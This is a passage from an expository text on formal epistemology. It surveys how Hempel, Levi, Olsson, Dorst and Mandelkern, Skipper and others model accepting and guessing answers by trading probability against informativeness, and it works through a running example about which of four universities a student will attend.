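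Some results are still hard to accept. Any answer with a probability below one half has a negative expected utility, so "Yale" scores worse than "not Yale" (0.06), although "Yale" is the more natural guess. And if we know nothing that favors any school, so that each has a probability of 25%, an answer that names three schools has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, the highest of any answer. We would then do best to exclude one school at random, which avoids a contradiction but is not a sensible response to having no idea.

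### Hintikka and Pietarinen's penalty

Jaakko Hintikka and Juhani Pietarinen, in *Semantic Information and Inductive Logic* (1966), kept Hempel's reward for accepting a true hypothesis but changed the penalty for accepting a false one. If h is false, then "not h" is true, and someone who accepted h has missed the information in "not h". The penalty is therefore the content of "not h".

This reverses the order of the penalties. For Hempel, the penalty is 0.75 for a false "Yale" and 0.25 for a false "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", because the first answer is more informative. For Hintikka and Pietarinen, if the four schools start out equally probable, the penalty for a false "Yale" is only 0.25, since "not Yale" would have ruled out just one school. The penalty for a false "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" is 0.75, since its negation would have implied that Latif was going to NYU.

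Let P(h) be the probability of h before some evidence e comes in, and P(h given e) its probability afterwards. The content of h is 1 − P(h), and the content of "not h" is P(h). The expected utility of accepting h is then:

P(h given e) × (1 − P(h)) − (1 − P(h given e)) × P(h) = P(h given e) − P(h)

The result is the amount by which the evidence has raised the probability of h. Levi's formula, as presented in Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* (2014), reduces to the same amount when his parameter q equals 1.

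Suppose again that all four schools seemed equally likely until we learned where earlier applicants had gone. "Yale" then scores 0.38 − 0.25, or 0.13. "Yale or Harvard" scores 0.18, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" scores 0.13, and "one of the four" scores zero. The best answer includes exactly the schools whose chances have risen. "Yale" now beats "not Yale", which scores −0.13. If the evidence had left all four schools equally likely, every answer would have scored zero, so excluding a school at random would have gained nothing.

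But a rise in probability is a poor guide to what to believe. Suppose a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1% to 10%. "She has the disease" scores 0.099 and "she does not" scores −0.099, so accepting that she has it scores best, even though she is 90% likely not to have it. Similarly, if new evidence lowers the probability of a well-established theory from 99% to 98%, accepting its negation scores 0.01 and accepting the theory scores −0.01.

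Under the new penalty, judging claims separately can still lead someone to accept inconsistent ones. The evidence about earlier applicants raised the probabilities of both "Yale" and "Harvard", so each scores better than suspending judgment. Someone who considered them one at a time, on that evidence alone, would accept both, although Latif can attend only one.

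## Levi's rule for choosing how specific to be

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the American philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that someone with a question should compare every possible answer, from the most specific to the least informative, and accept only the best.

Like Hempel, Levi thought that the value of an answer should depend only on the aims of inquiry. Seidenfeld recalls in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that Levi argued against Rudner on this point in two early papers. Levi held that the seriousness of a scientific mistake can reflect scientific values, which we should not confuse with economic, ethical or political ones.

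### Suspending judgment in part

Levi starts with an inquirer's full beliefs, meaning everything they treat as certain, and a question those beliefs leave open. He calls the set of complete answers to the question the ultimate partition. For Latif, these answers are the four schools. The inquirer chooses which complete answers to reject and accepts that one of the rest is true. Rejecting NYU, for example, means accepting "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". Rejecting nothing means accepting only "one of the four", which is complete suspension of judgment. Levi also includes rejecting all four schools, which would leave the inquirer believing a contradiction, so there are sixteen options in total.

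Levi added partial suspense to Hempel's three options. An inquirer in partial suspense rules out some complete answers and stays undecided among the rest. Levi thought philosophers were wrong to treat doubt as all or nothing. If three candidates are running in an election, someone who recommends predicting a winner has to show that this serves the inquiry better than remaining undecided between two of them, rather than leave that option off the list without an argument.

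In Levi's theory, accepting an answer is a much stronger commitment than guessing. According to Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, someone who accepts "Yale or Harvard" becomes certain of it and no longer regards Stanford as a real possibility. They may later find a reason to reopen the question, but until then they reason and act as if it were settled that Latif won't go to Stanford.

### Combining truth and content

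Levi's inquirer wants to avoid error and to gain information. Let T be 1 if an answer is true and 0 if it is false. Let Cont(A) be the content of answer A, defined as 1 − M(A), where M behaves like a probability. The utility of accepting A is a weighted average of the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αT + (1 − α)Cont(A)

The second term is the same whether A is true or false, so even a false answer gets full credit for its content. Hempel's utility instead counted the content of a false hypothesis as a loss.

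The inquirer doesn't know whether A is true but has a credence in it, Q(A), which is also the expected value of T. The expected utility of accepting A is therefore:

αQ(A) + (1 − α)(1 − M(A))

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, shows how to simplify this. Dividing by α, and writing q for (1 − α)/α, gives Q(A) + q − qM(A). The q in the middle is the same for every answer, so removing it leaves their order unchanged. What remains is Levi's index:

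Q(A) − qM(A)

Levi calls q the inquirer's degree of boldness. We can see what it means by comparing an answer with complete suspense. "One of the four" has a Q and an M of 1, so its index is 1 − q. Another answer does better when Q(A) − qM(A) is greater than 1 − q, which is the same as saying:

1 − Q(A) < q × Cont(A)

The left side is the risk of error. An answer is better than suspending judgment if this risk is smaller than q times the answer's content. "Yale" has a 62% risk of error and a content of 0.75, so it is better than suspending judgment only if q is above 0.83.

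Content therefore affects which answers are worth accepting, unlike in Hempel's treatment of a single hypothesis. This is because Levi assigns a true answer a utility of 1 − qM(A) and a false one −qM(A), so an error always lowers utility by 1, regardless of the answer's content.

Levi limits q to values between 0 and 1 because he requires that no false answer be worth more than a true one. The least valuable true answer is the empty one, which amounts to suspending judgment and is worth 1 − q. The most valuable false answer is the contradiction, which has a Q and an M of zero and is therefore worth 0. If q were above 1, the contradiction would be worth more than suspending judgment. An inquirer with a q of 0 cares only about avoiding error and never goes beyond what they already believe.

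### Rejecting complete answers one by one

Both Q and M add up over complete answers. If M is 0.25 for each school, the index for "Yale or Harvard" is (0.38 − 0.25q) + (0.30 − 0.25q). Including a school raises the total if its own term is positive and lowers it if the term is negative. To find the best of the sixteen options, then, the inquirer only has to look at each school separately:

Reject x if Q(x) < qM(x)

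When the two sides are equal, including x does not change the total, and Levi's rule for ties is to keep x. The inquirer then accepts that one of the remaining complete answers is true.

This procedure never ends in a contradiction if q is at most 1. The credences in the complete answers add up to 1, and so do their M values, so at least one complete answer must have a credence as large as its M value, and the inquirer won't reject that answer. With a q of 1.1 and four equally likely schools, each credence of 0.25 would fall below the threshold of 0.275, and the inquirer would reject all four.

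The rule's simplicity depends on the assumption that rejecting a complete answer adds the same amount of content however many others the inquirer has already rejected. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure cont has this property, but their measure inf does not. Levi could not have used inf in any case, because he gives false answers credit for their content and inf assigns a contradiction infinitely many bits.

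### The color of a liquid

Olsson illustrates the rule with an inquirer who wants to predict the color of a liquid after a chemical reaction, because the experiment would be difficult or expensive. The liquid will be red, white or blue. The inquirer has a credence of 0.9 in red, 0.09 in white and 0.01 in blue, and M is 1/3 for each color.

When q is 0.3, the inquirer rejects any color with a credence below 0.1. White falls just below that threshold, so the inquirer accepts "red". Its index is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.80, compared with 0.99 − 0.2, or 0.79, for "red or white". When q is 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.067. The inquirer now rejects only blue and accepts "red or white", which has an index of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for "red". The change comes at a q of 0.27. The bolder inquirer has settled the question without running the experiment, while the more cautious one may still decide to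 run it.

### How specific to be about Latif

If M is 0.25 for each school, the rule rejects NYU when its probability, 0.12, is less than 0.25q, so when q is above 0.48. It rejects Stanford when q is above 0.8. It would reject Harvard only if q were above 1.2, which Levi doesn't allow. The table gives the index for the most probable answer of each size at three values of q, with the highest value in each column in bold.

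| Answer | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.58 | **0.43** | 0.21 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.48 | 0.38 | **0.23** |
| Yale | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Yale" is never the best answer, although it is the one many people would give. Even the boldest inquirer stops at "Yale or Harvard".

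But Levi lets an inquirer apply the rule again after accepting an answer. Once the inquirer accepts that Latif will go to Yale or Harvard, the credences become 56% and 44%, and each school has an M of 0.5. The inquirer now rejects Harvard if q is above 0.88, so a very bold inquirer would reach "Yale" in two steps. The second step is hard to justify by the original utilities. At a q of 0.9, "Yale" had an index of 0.16 and "Yale or Harvard" had 0.23, so the inquirer moves from the answer they rated best to one they rated lower.

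Even a single application of the rule can give a strange result for "Yale". Suppose the credences were 28% for Yale and 24% for each of the other three schools. With q above 0.96, the rule would reject all the others, and the inquirer would become certain of Yale on a probability of 28%. With the original credences, a probability of 38% was not enough. The result depends on whether each rival falls far enough below its M, so a single strong rival can keep the question open when three weaker ones cannot. Seidenfeld notes that under Levi's rule, a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. One can defend this as an acceptable consequence of valuing information, but it makes the highest degrees of boldness look reckless for anything stronger than a guess.

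The same calculation gives Levi a second way to grade beliefs. The bolder someone has to be to reject a school, the less they disbelieve that Latif will go there. Levi measures disbelief as 1 − Q(x)/M(x), or zero if that is negative, which gives 0.52 for NYU, 0.2 for Stanford and zero for Harvard and Yale. The degree of belief in a claim is the degree of disbelief in its negation, so "not NYU" gets 0.52 and "not Stanford" gets 0.2. "Neither NYU nor Stanford" also gets 0.2, the lower of the two, although its probability, 68%, is lower than that of either part. So someone can accept every claim above a threshold on Levi's scale and also accept what follows from those claims. Probability thresholds short of certainty don't generally allow this, as the lottery paradox shows.

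### One answer for each question

Levi's treatment of the lottery depends on which question the inquirer asks. Suppose the question is which ticket will win a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket has both a credence and an M of one in a million, so the rule eliminates no ticket for any q up to 1, and the inquirer suspends judgment completely.

If the question is instead whether ticket 1 will win, there are two complete answers, each with an M of 0.5. The rule rejects "yes" at any q above 0.000002, so almost everyone should accept that ticket 1 will lose. Levi endorsed both results. As Olsson (2006) argues in *Levi and the Lottery*, tying acceptance to a question is not much of a restriction, because people accept things to resolve some issue.

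The inquirer could still ask the same question about every ticket and conclude that all of them will lose. Olsson's solution is to forbid combining answers to different questions. The inquirer may add one answer to their beliefs, recalculate their credences and then consider the next question. Each remaining ticket's chance of winning rises as others are ruled out, so the inquirer eventually has to stop. With a q of 0.5, this happens when four tickets are left, since each then has a 25% chance of winning.

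This avoids the contradiction, but the result still depends on the order of the questions, as it did under Hempel's rule. Someone who works through the tickets in order will end up certain that the winner is one of the last four. Olsson sees no advantage in combining answers and therefore no loss in forbidding it. But it would be better to tell this person to ask which ticket will win, since that is what they want to know.

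Latif's case shows why the ban is necessary. For an inquirer with a q of 0.9, the best answer to "Where will Latif go?" is "Yale or Harvard". The best answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?" is "no", because the probability that he will, 0.38, is below the threshold of 0.45. Each answer makes sense for its own question, but together they imply that Latif will go to Harvard, which is only 30% likely. If the inquirer also asks whether he will go to Harvard, the best answer is again "no", and the three answers cannot all be true.

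### Who chooses the partition and the degree of boldness?

Because the rule depends so much on the question, whoever frames the question has considerable influence over the answer. Suppose we again split "Yale" into living on campus and living elsewhere, each with a credence of 0.19. Each of the five complete answers now has an M of 0.2. At a q of 1, the inquirer rejects both versions of Yale, along with NYU, and the best answer is "Harvard or Stanford". Splitting Yale has led the inquirer to rule out the most probable school.

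Seidenfeld describes the choice of partition as a value judgment. An inquirer who chooses the four schools decides that finer distinctions would add nothing relevant and coarser ones would leave out something they want to know. On this view, someone who doesn't care where Latif lives has used the wrong partition. But people don't always know in advance how much detail they care about.

Another remedy is to let M vary among complete answers. *Gambling with Truth* used the same M for all of them. *Information and inference* (Levi 1967) took the more general view that M measures the value of information and so need not match the inquirer's credences. Someone who cares little about living arrangements can assign an M of 0.125 to each version of Yale and 0.25 to each of the other schools. Both versions then survive at every permitted q, and the recommendations are the same as before.

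Keeping M separate from probability also avoids a problem with Hintikka and Pietarinen's theory. Levi's index becomes their measure, the rise in an answer's probability, if M is the earlier probability and q is 1. Their measure favored believing that a patient had a rare disease that was only 10% likely. If M is instead 0.5 for both "she has it" and "she does not", the index at a q of 1 is −0.4 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so her doctor would accept the second, more probable answer.

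Levi had a different objection to using the rise in probability. Before we knew that Latif would enroll at one of the four schools, "Yale" was less probable than "not Harvard, Stanford or NYU", since he might have gone somewhere else or nowhere. Now the two claims are equivalent and have the same probability, but a measure based on the change in probability would assign them different degrees of support. Levi's index gives them the same value because it depends only on the possibilities that are still open.

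The freedom to choose M is dangerous because it can make someone certain of a hypothesis they thought was probably false. Levi allows M to reflect simplicity, explanatory power or even agreement with a political or theological agenda. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.3 in a simple law and 0.7 in a complicated one, and values simplicity enough to give the simple law an M of 0.2 and the complicated one an M of 0.8. If q is 0.9, the scientist rejects the complicated law, because 0.7 is less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and becomes certain of the simple one.

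Levi did not claim that simplicity makes a law more likely to be true. He thought that nature is uniform in some respects and not in others, and that building a preference for simplicity into one's credences is closer to blind optimism than to reason. His theory at least keeps that preference separate from the evidence. He answered a similar complaint, about using M to choose an inquiry's initial credences, by saying that making a bias explicit helps people keep it under critical control. This is a good reason to state M openly, but it doesn't settle which M to use.

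The choice of q is just as open. Levi originally called q the degree of caution, although it rises as caution falls, and Jeffrey suggested "boldness" instead. Olsson thinks it reasonable for people to differ. In his view, people who buy lottery tickets are more cautious than others about ruling out that they will win, which is not irrational. James had also left the balance between seeking truth and avoiding error to temperament. Levi's rule still excludes some answers whatever q is. If all the complete answers have the same M, the rule never allows someone to reject a school while keeping a less probable one, so "Harvard" and "Yale or NYU" are never acceptable answers about Latif.

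### Is "red or white" an answer?

Levi counts every disjunction of complete answers as a potential answer to the question. Olsson finds this implausible. He thinks that an answer, in the ordinary sense, ends the inquiry, and that someone who asked for the color of a liquid they knew to be red, white or blue would not be satisfied with "red or white". The answer "red, white or blue" would only tell them what they already knew.

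Olsson considers several defenses Levi might offer. "Red or white" answers the more modest question of what the evidence allows us to conclude about the color, but the inquirer didn't originally ask that. Levi's case for partial suspense shows that accepting "red or white" should be an option, but not that it is an answer. Levi could also call it a partial answer because it rules out blue. Olsson accepts this but notes that the same defense doesn't work for "red, white or blue", which brings the inquirer no closer to knowing the color.

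He concludes that Levi should keep the disjunctions as options but stop calling all of them answers. This would change none of the calculations, so the dispute is mostly about words. But it shows that choosing the best option is separate from finishing the inquiry, since someone who accepts "red or white" can still run the experiment later. Levi wrote in 1967 that if evidence costs almost nothing to collect, an inquirer will keep looking for it until they can accept a complete answer.

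### Contradictions that outrank sensible guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern object to how Levi's index ranks answers below the top-ranked one. When the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" has an index of 0.38 − q/2, which is negative if q is above 0.76. A contradiction always has an index of zero, so an inquirer that bold would have to rate "He'll go to Yale, and he won't" above "He'll go to Yale".

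Levi can reply that the index is only for finding the best option, which is never a contradiction. At a q of 0.9, "yes" has an index of −0.07 but "no" has 0.17, so the inquirer accepts "no". This reply is adequate for someone choosing what to believe, but not for someone comparing answers that other people have given, because those may not include the best one. The problem arises because the index credits false answers for their content, so a contradiction gets full credit for ruling everything out even though it must be false. Dorst and Mandelkern avoid this by multiplying an answer's probability by a reward for specificity, so a contradiction always scores zero and any answer that might be true scores more.

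Dorst and Mandelkern also object that Levi's rule doesn't allow anyone to guess that a fair coin will land heads. "Heads" has an index of 0.5 − 0.5q, half that of suspending judgment, so the rule favors suspending judgment whenever q is less than 1. When q is 1, both indices are zero, and the rule for ties also favors suspending judgment. They think "heads" is a perfectly good guess. They are right about guesses, but Levi was describing how people should become certain of things, and nobody should become certain that a fair coin will land heads.

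### Giving up beliefs

Levi later extended the approach to giving up beliefs. Suppose one person is certain that Latif will go to Yale and another that he will go to Harvard. If they respect each other's opinions, both can retreat to "Yale or Harvard" and look for evidence together. Retreating adds no new claim, so it can lose information but can't introduce an error. In *The value of truth and the value of information*, Rott (2006) points out that Levi therefore uses both truth and information to decide which beliefs to add, but only information to decide which to give up.

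Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, recommend the retreat that loses the least informational value. They can't measure that value by Cont alone, because they think an inquirer facing two equally good retreats should keep only the beliefs common to both, and those shared beliefs generally have less Cont than either retreat. They therefore use a "damped" measure, which gives the shared beliefs the same value as the less valuable of the two retreats. When the retreats are equally valuable, keeping only the shared beliefs loses no further value. Rott considers this part of Levi's theory less successful than his account of adding beliefs.

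## Guessing as a choice between probability and specificity

Levi's rule specifies when to become certain of an answer, but a guess needs much less support. "Yale" is a good guess even though it is probably false. Dorst and Mandelkern kept Levi's method of comparing all the answers to a question but combined probability and content differently to suit guesses.

### Which guesses sound right

Dorst and Mandelkern think four of the fifteen possible answers about Latif sound natural: "Yale", "Yale or Harvard", "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" and, from someone who doesn't want to commit, "one of the four". The other eleven sound odd to them, even those more probable than "Yale", such as "Yale or Stanford" (58%).

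Simple rules fail to pick out the four good guesses. Requiring a guess to be more likely than not would rule out "Yale", and requiring it to name the most probable school would rule out "Yale or Harvard". Any probability threshold low enough to admit "Yale" at 38% would also admit "Harvard or Stanford" at 50%, which is a bad guess.

Dorst and Mandelkern describe the pattern with a few constraints, drawn largely from Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022). The most important is filtering, which requires a guess that includes one answer to include every more probable answer too. A guess that includes Stanford must therefore also include Yale and Harvard. Fit requires a guess to consist of complete answers, joined by "or" if there are several, with no unrelated details such as the weather. Optionality allows a guess to name any number of schools, from one to all four. Finally,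 whether a guess is good depends on the question. "Yale" is a good reply to "Where will Latif go?" but a poor one to "Will Latif go to Yale?", where the only alternative, "no", is more probable.

Together, filtering, fit and optionality allow exactly the four natural guesses. These constraints rule out a larger share of possible answers as the number of complete answers grows. If a question has ten complete answers, no two equally probable, only ten of its 1,023 possible answers satisfy the constraints.

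### Thinking as guessing

Holguín set out to explain what it is to think something, in the ordinary sense of "I think he'll go to Yale". People say such things while admitting that they aren't sure. Suppose one woman holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. It is reasonable to think that she will win, although she will probably lose. Holguín argues that no probability is too low for such a thought to be reasonable. If she held 10 tickets out of 1,000 and everyone else held one, it would still be reasonable to think that she would win.

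New evidence can make a claim more probable but less reasonable to think. Suppose a horse's chance of winning rises from 40% to 45% while a rival's rises from 35% to 50%. Someone who thought the first horse would win should no longer think so.

Holguín starts from the guess a person has actually made, which has to satisfy filtering. The person then thinks whatever follows from that guess together with what they are already sure of. Holguín first considers the theory that we may think whatever follows from the most probable complete answer, but this allows too much. Suppose horses A, B, C and D have chances of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% of winning. "A will win" implies "A or C will win", so the theory would let someone think that A or C will win without having a view about A in particular. That would be unreasonable, since B is likelier to win than C.

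Several guesses usually satisfy filtering, so two people with the same evidence and the same credences can think different things. Holguín concludes that what we think is often a choice, though we need not make it consciously. This should not alarm us much, because thinking something commits us to very little. Someone who thinks that Latif will go to Yale need not bet on it, assert it outright or plan around it. Holguín also finds a strong case that "think" and "believe" mean the same thing. If they do, most philosophical theories of belief are about something else, perhaps being sure.

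Holguín's version of filtering is slightly stricter than Dorst and Mandelkern's. Both forbid a guess that includes one answer but leaves out a more probable one, and Holguín's also forbids leaving out an equally probable one. It is therefore never rational, on Holguín's version, to think that a fair coin will land heads, though Dorst and Mandelkern's version allows that guess.

### The value of a guess

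Dorst and Mandelkern explain the constraints by supposing that people choose the guess with the highest expected value. For a guess p, that value is:

P(p) × J^c

P(p) is the guesser's credence in p, and c is the guess's content, the share of complete answers it rules out. J, named after William James, is a number, 1 or higher, that represents how much the guesser values being specific. A true guess is worth J^c and a false one is worth nothing.

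Dorst and Mandelkern give every false guess the same value because they think all such guesses fail equally. Suppose Latif goes to Stanford, but one person guesses "Yale" and another guesses "Yale or Harvard". Both ruled out the true answer, and neither guess seems better than the other. Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge that some false guesses may seem closer to the truth than others, but set this aside.

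The reward for a true guess has to meet three conditions. An empty guess should earn the same basic amount, here 1, whatever J is. When J is 1, every true guess should earn that amount. And as a guess comes to rule out nearly everything, its reward should approach J. Raising J to the power c meets all three conditions, but so does the simpler formula 1 + (J − 1)c. Under the simpler formula, however, "Yale or Harvard" would beat "Yale" at every value of J, so "Yale" could never be the best guess.

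With four schools, each school that a guesser rules out multiplies the reward by J^(1/4) and lowers the probability of being right. Ruling out NYU reduces the probability from 1 to 0.88, so it is worthwhile if 0.88 × J^(1/4) is more than 1. The same reasoning gives all three switching points:

Rule out NYU: J > (1 ÷ 0.88)⁴ = 1.67

Rule out Stanford too: J > (0.88 ÷ 0.68)⁴ = 2.80

Rule out Harvard too: J > (0.68 ÷ 0.38)⁴ = 10.25

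The table shows the expected values at four levels of J, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Guess | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |

"Yale" is now the best guess for anyone whose J is above 10.25, although a single application of Levi's rule never selects it. When J is 10.25, a correct "Yale" is worth 5.7 times as much as a correct "one of the four".

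### Why the best guess skips nothing

Filtering follows directly. Suppose a guess includes Stanford but leaves out Harvard, which is more probable. Replacing Stanford with Harvard leaves the number of excluded schools unchanged, so the reward for being right stays the same, but the guess becomes more probable and its expected value rises. The same replacement improves any guess that leaves out an answer more probable than one it includes, whatever J is.

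Fit has a similar proof. Dropping the London weather from a guess makes it more probable, and it still rules out the same schools.

Both proofs assume only that a true guess is worth more than a false one and that, apart from its truth, a guess's value depends only on how many complete answers it rules out. Someone who rejects Dorst and Mandelkern's formula can therefore still accept filtering and fit.

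Optionality does depend on the formula. It holds because the proportional gain in probability shrinks as schools are added to a guess in order of probability. Each new school adds no more probability than the one before, and adds it to a larger total. In Latif's case, the second school raises the probability by 79%, the third by 29% and the fourth by 14%. The switching points are powers of these ratios, so they always come in the same order, and a guess of each size is best over some range of J.

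### Skipper's alternative measure

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the general approach but objects to how Dorst and Mandelkern measure content. One objection concerns cases in which all the complete answers are equally likely. When J is 4, "heads" and "heads or tails" have the same expected value for a fair coin. For a fair die, the same J gives "one" a value of 0.53, all six numbers together a value of 1, and any four numbers a value of 1.06. The best guess about the die is then four numbers picked at random, although we might expect a person who is indifferent about the coin to be indifferent about the die too.

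Skipper finds this odd. A gambler who doesn't mind risk values a bet that pays $6 if the die lands on one and a bet that pays $1 whatever happens equally, since both pay $1 on average. He thinks there should likewise be a neutral attitude to guessing, on which all guesses are equally good when all answers are equally likely. The objection also applies to Latif's case. If the four schools were equally likely, a guesser with a J of 4 would do best to leave out one school at random, a weakness that Hempel's utility shares.

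His other objection concerns long lists of unlikely answers. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and "someone else" has 1%. "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" as long as J is above 1.03. Now suppose we list the other players separately. Each player is then a smaller share of the list, so excluding Mickelson adds less to a guess's value. With a J of 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 other players, even though Woods's and Mickelson's chances haven't changed. Skipper thinks the comparison between two guesses should depend only on how probable they are and how many complete answers each leaves open.

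He therefore replaces the share of answers ruled out with a logarithm. If a question has n complete answers and a guess leaves k of them open, its content is:

log(n/k)

Its expected value is its probability times J raised to this power. The logarithm is natural, so the neutral point is J = e (about 2.72), where the reward for a true guess is n/k, as in the gambler's bets. The length of the list no longer matters when comparing two guesses, because n affects both in the same way. Narrowing two answers down to one multiplies the reward by the same amount whether the list has three players or three hundred.

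This is again the choice between Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures. When all complete answers have equal weight, Dorst and Mandelkern's share equals cont, and Skipper's logarithm is inf in different units. The difference is large for questions with many answers. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a woman's birthday is in March and 50% sure that it is March 14. On Dorst and Mandelkern's measure, "March 14" beats "March" only if J is above about 4,000, because both answers rule out nearly the whole year. On Skipper's measure, a J of 1.23 is enough. His measure seems much better suited to questions like this one.

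In Latif's case, Skipper's measure gives switching points of 1.56, 1.89 and 2.32, and the same four guesses remain available. But the measure doesn't always satisfy optionality. In a race between Ajax (50%), Benji (26%) and Cody (24%), no value of J makes "Ajax or Benji" the best guess, because going from two horses to one raises the reward by more than going from three to two. As J increases, "Ajax" overtakes "one of the three" before "Ajax or Benji" does. If Benji instead has 30% and Cody 20%, "Ajax or Benji" is best when J is between 1.73 and 1.97.

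Skipper doubts that optionality always holds. If Benji and Cody had exactly the same chance, it would be strange to name one and not the other, and on his theory people shouldn't. He admits that the cutoff, at about a 27.4% chance for Benji, looks arbitrary, but replies that nobody stipulated it. Some experimental evidence supports his view. In *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien 2025), people guessed the color of a ball from a box with five balls of one color, three each of two others, and one of a fourth. They mostly named one color or three, and on Skipper's measure naming two is never best for that box.

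His argument about long lists is less convincing. Suppose Woods has a 50% chance, Mickelson 40% and a third professional 10%. The third player withdraws, and a hundred amateurs, each with a 0.1% chance, take his place. Skipper thinks it would be odd for this change to make someone switch from "Woods" to "Woods or Mickelson". Dorst and Mandelkern think that replacing Stanford and NYU with 32 schools at about 1% each would make "Yale or Harvard" a more natural guess, because those two would stand out. Both reactions are understandable, and perhaps people differ.

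### Permissible guesses without a utility function

Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, argue that the constraints don't require a utility function. They borrow a method that economists and scientists use when they have two goals and no agreed way to trade one for the other. A guess is permissible if no other guess is at least as good in both probability and specificity and better in one of them. "Yale or Stanford" fails this test because "Yale or Harvard" is equally specific and more probable. "Yale" passes because no more probable guess is as specific.

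The permissible guesses are the most probable guesses of each size. For Latif, these are again the four natural ones. Linnemann and Azhar call them the Pareto front, after the economists' term for options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Linnemann and Azhar require only that a guess become more specific as it leaves fewer answers open, so they don't have to choose between Skipper's measure and Dorst and Mandelkern's.

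The simpler theory keeps the two aims of epistemic utility theory but drops the reward for a true guess, the instruction to maximize expected value, and J. It assumes fit, by considering only guesses made up of complete answers, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern derive it. Overall, though, it needs fewer assumptions. If J can take any value, Dorst and Mandelkern permit exactly the same guesses, so the simpler theory is equally good for deciding which guesses are permissible.

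Several guesses can be permissible, and the account doesn't specify which to choose. Linnemann and Azhar suggest considering how much probability each step toward a more specific guess loses. Starting from "one of the four", the steps lower the probability by 12, 20 and 30 percentage points, and a guesser can stop when the next loss seems too large. But judging whether a loss is too large requires a measure of how much specificity the step gains. If ruling out each school counts as an equal gain, the last step loses the most probability for what it gains. If the gain is measured in bits, the three steps lose 29, 34 and 30 points per bit, so the middle step has the highest loss for its gain. Choosing a guess therefore depends on the disputed question of how to measure content.

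This approach also makes it easy to describe how guesses improve. The usual examples hold credences fixed, but thinking harder can change them. Suppose someone has to guess how many piano tuners work in Chicago and can say only that it is between 10 and 10,000. They might reason that the city has 3 million people, about four to a household, that one household in 50 has a piano, and that each piano needs tuning three times a year. That makes 45,000 tunings a year, and a tuner who does three a day for 150 days a year can do 450, so the city needs about 100 tuners. Even if this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, the range has narrowed to between 10 and 1,000, so the guesser can be more specific without being less likely to be right.

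### When two good guesses contradict each other

With a J of 12, the best guess about where Latif will go is "Yale". The best guess about whether he will go to Yale is "no", since "yes" and "no" each rule out half of the complete answers to that question and "no" is more probable. The two guesses contradict each other. Teague argues in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that theories of guessing have not taken this conflict seriously enough.

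The obvious defense is that the guesses answer different questions. Teague replies that the questions overlap, because "Latif will go to Yale" is a complete answer to both, so someone who guesses "Yale" in answer to the first has taken a view on the second. He also points out that people often answer a large question by dividing it into smaller ones. A detective who can't identify the murderer may ask whether it was the butler. Teague argues that this strategy only makes sense if our guesses about the parts have to agree with our guess about the whole. But someone who asked about each of the four schools in turn would guess "no" every time.

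Ordinary speech seems to support him. It sounds wrong to say "My best guess is that Latif won't go to Yale" and then wonder which of the four schools, including Yale, he will choose. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly notice that if someone has just guessed "Yale" and we ask, "So, do you think he'll go to Yale?", the natural reply is "yes". They suggest that the person is still thinking about which school Latif will choose, and is answering that question instead.

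Holguín discusses a similar case. A spy has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The best guess about his city is London, but the best guess about his country is Germany. Nobody would state both guesses together. Holguín's explanation is that the meaning of "think" changes slightly with the question and speakers don't notice. He compares "Ann can speak Finnish, but she can only speak English", which sounds contradictory even though she could learn Finnish and currently speaks only English. Teague finds this hard to accept for guesses, because the speaker has stated both questions out loud and has almost certainly noticed them. Teague offers no solution of his own.

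One possible reply is that dividing a question works because we find out the answers to the parts rather than guess them. If the detective learns that the butler has an alibi, she can rule him out. Guessing that Latif won't go to Yale doesn't rule out Yale, since he still has a 38% chance of going there. On this view, people should not use one guess as a premise for the next, just as Olsson forbids combining answers to different questions under Levi's rule. But this doesn't explain why the combined guesses sound so bad. A person who wants all their guesses to agree can take every answer from a single guess, but then they have to answer "yes" to "Will he go to Yale?" when "no" is much more likely. Their credences are consistent throughout, and the conflict arises only when they have to turn those credences into a single answer to each question.

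### What determines J?

Dorst and Mandelkern think of J as part of a person's state of mind, like their credences or attitude to risk, and distinguish it from practical reasons for saying something. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number. This doesn't show that you value specificity highly, because the number may not be what you would privately guess.

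Dorst and Mandelkern also let J change from one question to the next. In their example from the 2020 Democratic primary, the chances were 35% for Biden, 28% for Sanders, 18% for Warren, 13% for Bloomberg and 6% for Buttigieg. Someone might guess "Yale" about Latif and "Biden, Sanders or Warren" about the primary. The first guess requires a J above 10.25, and the second requires one between 2.10 and 3.51. They accept that a reasonable person can make both guesses. They suggest that listeners can tell which J a speaker is using from phrases such as "surely" and "I'd guess, but it's hard to say".

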